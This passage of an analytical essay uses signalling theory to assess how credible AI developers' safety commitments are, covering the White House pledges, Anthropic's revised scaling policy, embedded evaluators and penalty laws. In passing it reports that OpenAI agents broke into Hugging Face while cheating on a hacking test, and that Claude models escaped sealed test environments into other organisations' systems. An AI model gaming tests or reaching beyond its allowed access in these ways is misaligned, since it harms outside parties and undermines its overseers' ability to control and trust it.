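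A third speculative proposal would automatically disable important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres, if the United States struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent, since United Nations sanctions would return under it unless the Security Council voted to stop them. However, a false or forged alarm could disable the assets even if the United States had attacked nobody.

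Other measures could start sooner. The United States could:

- discuss its intentions regularly with adversaries
- write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI systems should behave
- appoint officials with a record of restraint
- give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes and the use of force

Patell and Guest doubt that any one of these would be enough, but think that several together might be. Some could backfire. New rules for weapons developed with AI might lead an adversary to conclude that such weapons were close.

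### Why the adversary need not be certain

Restraint becomes easier to demonstrate when the adversary is unsure how dangerous the United States will be. Suppose the adversary would lose 4 by starting a war now and 20 if the United States exploited its advantage. It will not start a war as long as it thinks the chance of exploitation is at most 4/20, or one in five.

The adversary might think there is an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an even chance that the United States would get it if so, and an even chance that the United States would then exploit it. The overall chance of exploitation is one in eight, which is below the adversary's one-in-five threshold for attacking, so it doesn't attack even without a signal. If it were sure that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the chance would be one in two. Measures to show restraint would then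 have to reduce the chance to one in five, but they wouldn't have to remove all doubt.

Patell and Guest conclude that a credible commitment is difficult to make when the adversary is confident that the United States will gain the advantage and would want to exploit it. They find it much more feasible when the adversary is uncertain, which they consider the realistic case. It would also help if the adversary expected to catch up later, because the commitment would have to last only until then.

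However, a restrained government may become aggressive or lose an election to aggressive opponents. If that is the only danger, the adversary holds off as long as it thinks the chance of such a change is at most one in five. This assumes that the penalty for breaking the promise is too small to restrain an aggressive government, since a large enough penalty would restrain any government.

### Developers who misjudge themselves

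The developer's game assumes that a developer knows its own type. But its managers may wrongly believe that they are careful, and a new chief executive or a tempting lead over competitors may change how they act.

Suppose that 50 of 100 developers are careful, and that half of the careless ones think they are careful too. Those 25 accept access because they expect it to cost 4. Acceptance then raises the chance that a developer is careful from one in two to only two in three. Access is still useful because inspectors may find faults that the managers missed, whereas a safety budget or a promise gives outsiders no way to check for them.

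### Safety work that also improves the product

Another difficulty is that a company may have commercial reasons to spend money on safety. Patell and Guest point out that such spending is better evidence of a sender's intentions if it exceeds what the sender would have spent anyway. Developers already want AI systems that follow instructions reliably, because customers do. If a safety budget of 6 leads to product improvements worth 5, its net cost is only 1 for either type.

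Better safety research may speed up the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers audits that make safety research more productive. In the model, companies respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the gain. A rival that sees a large safety budget may therefore be right to expect a stronger competitor.

### Audiences that can't read the signal

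Access separates careful developers from careless ones only if the inspectors can recognise carelessness. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural assurance, which judges AI systems by how they behave, can't verify the safety claims that governance now depends on. Brundage wrote that no testing of AI systems before release had come close to his standard. If inspectors miss half of a careless developer's faults and its cost of access falls to 7.5, the developer will accept access and gain 2.5.

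Regulators may also misread the signals they see. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments. A company might regard a six-month delay as an enormous sacrifice, while officials used to slower industries barely notice it. Officials also may not know whether the company delayed to run safety tests, wait for chips or fix a fault that would have annoyed its customers.

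## How AI developers' safety commitments have fared

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers, guard them against theft and tell the public about the models' limits. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises were voluntary, and the government set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

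In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company restricts access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published about itself by the end of 2024, and gave the company a point for each measure these documents showed it had taken.

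### Scores for the 2023 promises

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, came first with 83 per cent, and Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the search ended. The weakest area was the security of model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero in this area.

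A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate published evidence. Just one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything to the public, and a company may keep quiet about its security because describing it would help thieves. In the card game that illustrated unravelling, the receiver could assume that a hidden card was low because the sender had no reason to hide a high one. A company may have reason to hide even good security, so its silence is weaker evidence of a bad record. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and have little to guard.

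High scores have a similar weakness, because they rest on the companies' own accounts. They also can't show whether a company did anything because of its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have changed.

The companies at the top and bottom of the ranking had signed the same list of commitments. Signing was therefore close to a pooling equilibrium, and outsiders could learn little about how a company would behave from the fact that it had signed. The commitments were also worded so vaguely that it was hard to tell when a company had broken them.

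In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a promise that was easier to check. Each would publish a framework describing the risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Anthropic had published the first such framework in 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted one. By that count, at least four of the 16 signatories had none in early 2026. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a framework but can't easily tell whether it would stop when the framework required it to.

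In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a similar list of commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. It covers safety testing, data security and transparency. Signing it required as little of them as signing the White House list required of American companies, so outsiders can learn little from it until they can compare what the signatories have done.

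### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model became capable enough to need stronger safeguards, the company would have to introduce them or stop.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, and PC Gamer's headline, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was typical of the reaction. Anthropic did drop the general pledge, but in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) it still promises a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress into one.

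| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue that it has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
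| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In a close race the first situation doesn't arise, and the second requires Anthropic to know a lot about its competitors. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that this knowledge is very hard to get. He describes these promises as an attempt to signal intentions rather than a robust solution to the coordination problem. Outsiders could rarely prove that Anthropic had broken them. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, a freedom any company has.

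### Why Anthropic changed it

The company mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, like the opportunistic rival in the developer's game.

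Anthropic (2026) also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing doesn't establish that the risk is high either. Laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models appear before they finish. Meanwhile, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and one company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures alone.

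The old policy also rewarded a developer for reaching convenient conclusions. Suppose a developer would lose 10 by pausing. It can avoid that loss by judging that its model is still below the threshold. If there is a one in ten chance that outsiders later overturn this judgement, and the developer would then lose 40, its expected loss is only 4. A developer that decides for itself when its promise applies therefore has a reason to decide that it doesn't. Making the promise stricter, so that the developer would lose 20 by pausing, would strengthen that reason. Williams and Freund accept this argument as one of the company's justifications, and Karnofsky says he saw the pressure on risk assessments from inside.

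### What the old pledge had conveyed

The pledge always had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. A careful reader might therefore have concluded that Anthropic would stop only if others did.

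Many readers took Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to be a binding commitment. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. Another says that people chose careers because of the pledge. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for giving this impression, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change to the policy as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises.

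How much trust Anthropic should have lost depends on which types observers had in mind. Suppose they saw a 30 per cent chance that it would keep the pledge whatever happened, a 40 per cent chance that it was careful but would drop a pledge it thought harmful, and a 30 per cent chance that it was careless. The last two types would both rewrite the policy. After the rewrite, observers can rule out the first type, and the chance that the company is careful, which covers the first two types, falls from 70 to 57 per cent. One broken promise can therefore end a company's reputation for keeping promises but do much less damage to its reputation for caring about safety.

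The pledge was more than cheap talk while it lasted. It led Anthropic to build filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky believes the company would not have made them as robust without something like the policy. Anthropic introduced these protections in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost, then changed the policy when it expected the next set of protections to cost far more. If the penalty for breaking a promise is limited, a company should be expected to keep the promise only as long as keeping it costs less than breaking it.

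Anthropic rewrote the policy before it reached the levels that would have required the most expensive safeguards, which presumably damaged trust in it less than releasing a model in open breach of the old text would have. Still, Karnofsky first pushed for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to bring it about, so the promise was not easy to abandon.

### Would a pause have been believed?

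Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have moved governments to act. Karnofsky grants that this could happen in some circumstances. But in the politics of 2026, he expects that a company that paused alone would look deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that an offer to slow down is more credible from a company in the lead than from one that has fallen behind.

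They disagree about what officials would infer from a pause. A careless developer would be unlikely to give up its lead, so a pause would be good evidence of what the company believes. It would be weaker evidence that those beliefs were correct, which a government would want to know before restricting an industry.

Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a report on the risks of its models, which it publishes every three to six months. It must say so if it considers those risks significant, even when it decides to go ahead. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but doubt that admitting to unacceptable risk in one would cause as much alarm as a pause. They also point out that the company mostly assesses itself. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which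 helps oversee the company, the power to request such a review and approve the reviewers.

### Pausing after an incident

A pause is harder to interpret if it follows an incident. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills.

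A developer that paused work after a break-in like this would lose time and money, but a careless one might pause too, because carrying on would risk lawsuits, investigations and another attack. Suppose a careful developer would pause after such an incident 95 per cent of the time and a careless one 80 per cent. For an observer who had thought the two equally likely, a pause should raise the chance that the developer is careful from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent. If a careful developer would pause without an incident 20 per cent of the time and a careless one 2 per cent, an unprompted pause would raise that chance from 50 per cent to 91 per cent.

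Holding back a model because of a fault found in the company's own tests would be somewhat better evidence, since nobody outside would yet have been harmed. But customers don't want a system that exceeds its instructions, so a developer has a commercial reason to hold such a model back. A pause also can't show that a developer is able to control its models, because it may sincerely want to and not know how.

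### Letting outsiders in

On 12 September Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. Under the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to do the same. In the earlier example of the developer's game, this kind of access was the only measure a careless developer would refuse.

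Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work and already had a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. An auditor that might lose a larger contract has less reason to report bad news, so its approval is less informative.

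Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says that the team has six members, that they have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

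Gyges had objected in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company could withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's right to publish partly answers the objection about withdrawal. If Anthropic expelled the team after a critical report, outsiders would presumably hear about it and draw their own conclusions, so the company has made backing out costly. This protects less against gradual changes, such as keeping evaluators out of certain meetings, which outsiders might never notice.

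In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

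Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would reduce the value of access. In the earlier example, an even chance that an employee would report the deception was enough to stop a careless developer from letting auditors in and deceiving them. If frightened employees reported it only one time in five, the developer's expected loss from cheating would fall from 11 to 7.4. That is less than the 10 it could gain by being believed, so it would let the auditors in and deceive them.

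On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a weaker commitment, the accord it had signed at the White House, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

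### From a voluntary accord to fines

Six companies signed that accord with President Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

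The accord became more precise in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to set minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January 2027. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January date. These commitments are easier to check than the 2023 promises, because anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor. But there is no fine for missing a deadline, and a company could meet this one by hiring a lenient auditor. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

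California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act require the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, and penalize those that don't comply.

| Rule | What it penalises | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing | None |
| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish or follow a safety framework, or making false statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
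| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Failing to report, or making false statements | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union's AI Act | Breaking its rules for general-purpose models, or giving regulators false information | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

These laws turn some cheap talk into a promise that is costly to break. If regulators catch one false statement in four, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million to deter a statement worth $100 million to a developer. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, but a single fine in California or New York would do almost nothing to deter such a statement. An American case might still harm the company by exposing embarrassing documents.

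Audits can raise the chance of getting caught, which is the other part of the calculation. If regulators caught nine false statements in ten instead of one in four, a penalty of about $111 million would be enough to deter them. This is the argument for Illinois's audit requirement, provided that the auditors don't depend on the goodwill of the companies they check.

A company can avoid penalties for false statements by promising less. Anthropic calls the goals in its new safety plan public targets rather than hard commitments, and it meets its legal duties through a separate document. This may be sensible drafting, but it means that the statements a court could enforce may not be the ambitious ones that built the company's reputation.

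### Reputation near a finish line

Theory gives several reasons to expect reputation to restrain AI developers only weakly. Outsiders mostly see results, which depend partly on luck, and even bad results are hard to interpret. For example, Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models got out of test environments that should have been sealed and into the systems of other organisations. A developer that searches hard for such incidents and admits to them may seem worse than one that doesn't search.

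Outsiders have also had few chances to see whether developers keep their safety commitments. A postcard dealer on eBay shows thousands of buyers whether he is honest, but a developer's pledge to pause is tested only when a model is dangerous enough to require a pause. Anthropic changed its pledge before any of its models had reached that point.

The most serious difficulty is that developers may think the race is nearly over. Suppose breaking a promise earns a developer a one-time gain of 50, while being trusted adds 10 to its profit on each later release. The developer keeps the promise if it expects more than five further releases. If the prize for reaching a decisive capability first raises the gain from breaking the promise to 200, the developer must expect more than 20 releases to keep it. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the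 highest thresholds of the old policy within about two years. A developer who believed those models would settle the race would resemble the borrower in Camerer and Weigelt's experiment, who repaid the early loans and defaulted on the last ones.

Anthropic's record fits this pattern, since it kept the promises that required little sacrifice and withdrew those that required more as the deadline approached. But a careful developer who sincerely believed that pausing while others continued would make the world more dangerous would have done the same. Because the theory predicts the withdrawal in either case, we can't tell from it which kind of developer Anthropic is.

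However, AI companies may have reason to keep their promises because they deal with many of the same people every day. Business customers renew their contracts, companies ask investors for more money, and researchers can leave for a competitor. A company constantly makes promises to these groups and will deal with them many more times. Customers and investors may not protect public safety well, though, because they lose most when a product fails them and may lose little when it endangers strangers.

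Employees are better placed than outsiders to see how carefully a company works, and many joined because of what it had promised. Amodei called for a slower pace of development after researchers had left Anthropic and spoken publicly about the dangers. Karnofsky's defence of voluntary policies depends on staff who take them seriously and would be embarrassed to fall short. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. If employees believe that promise, a careless company would have more to fear from making it than a careful one.
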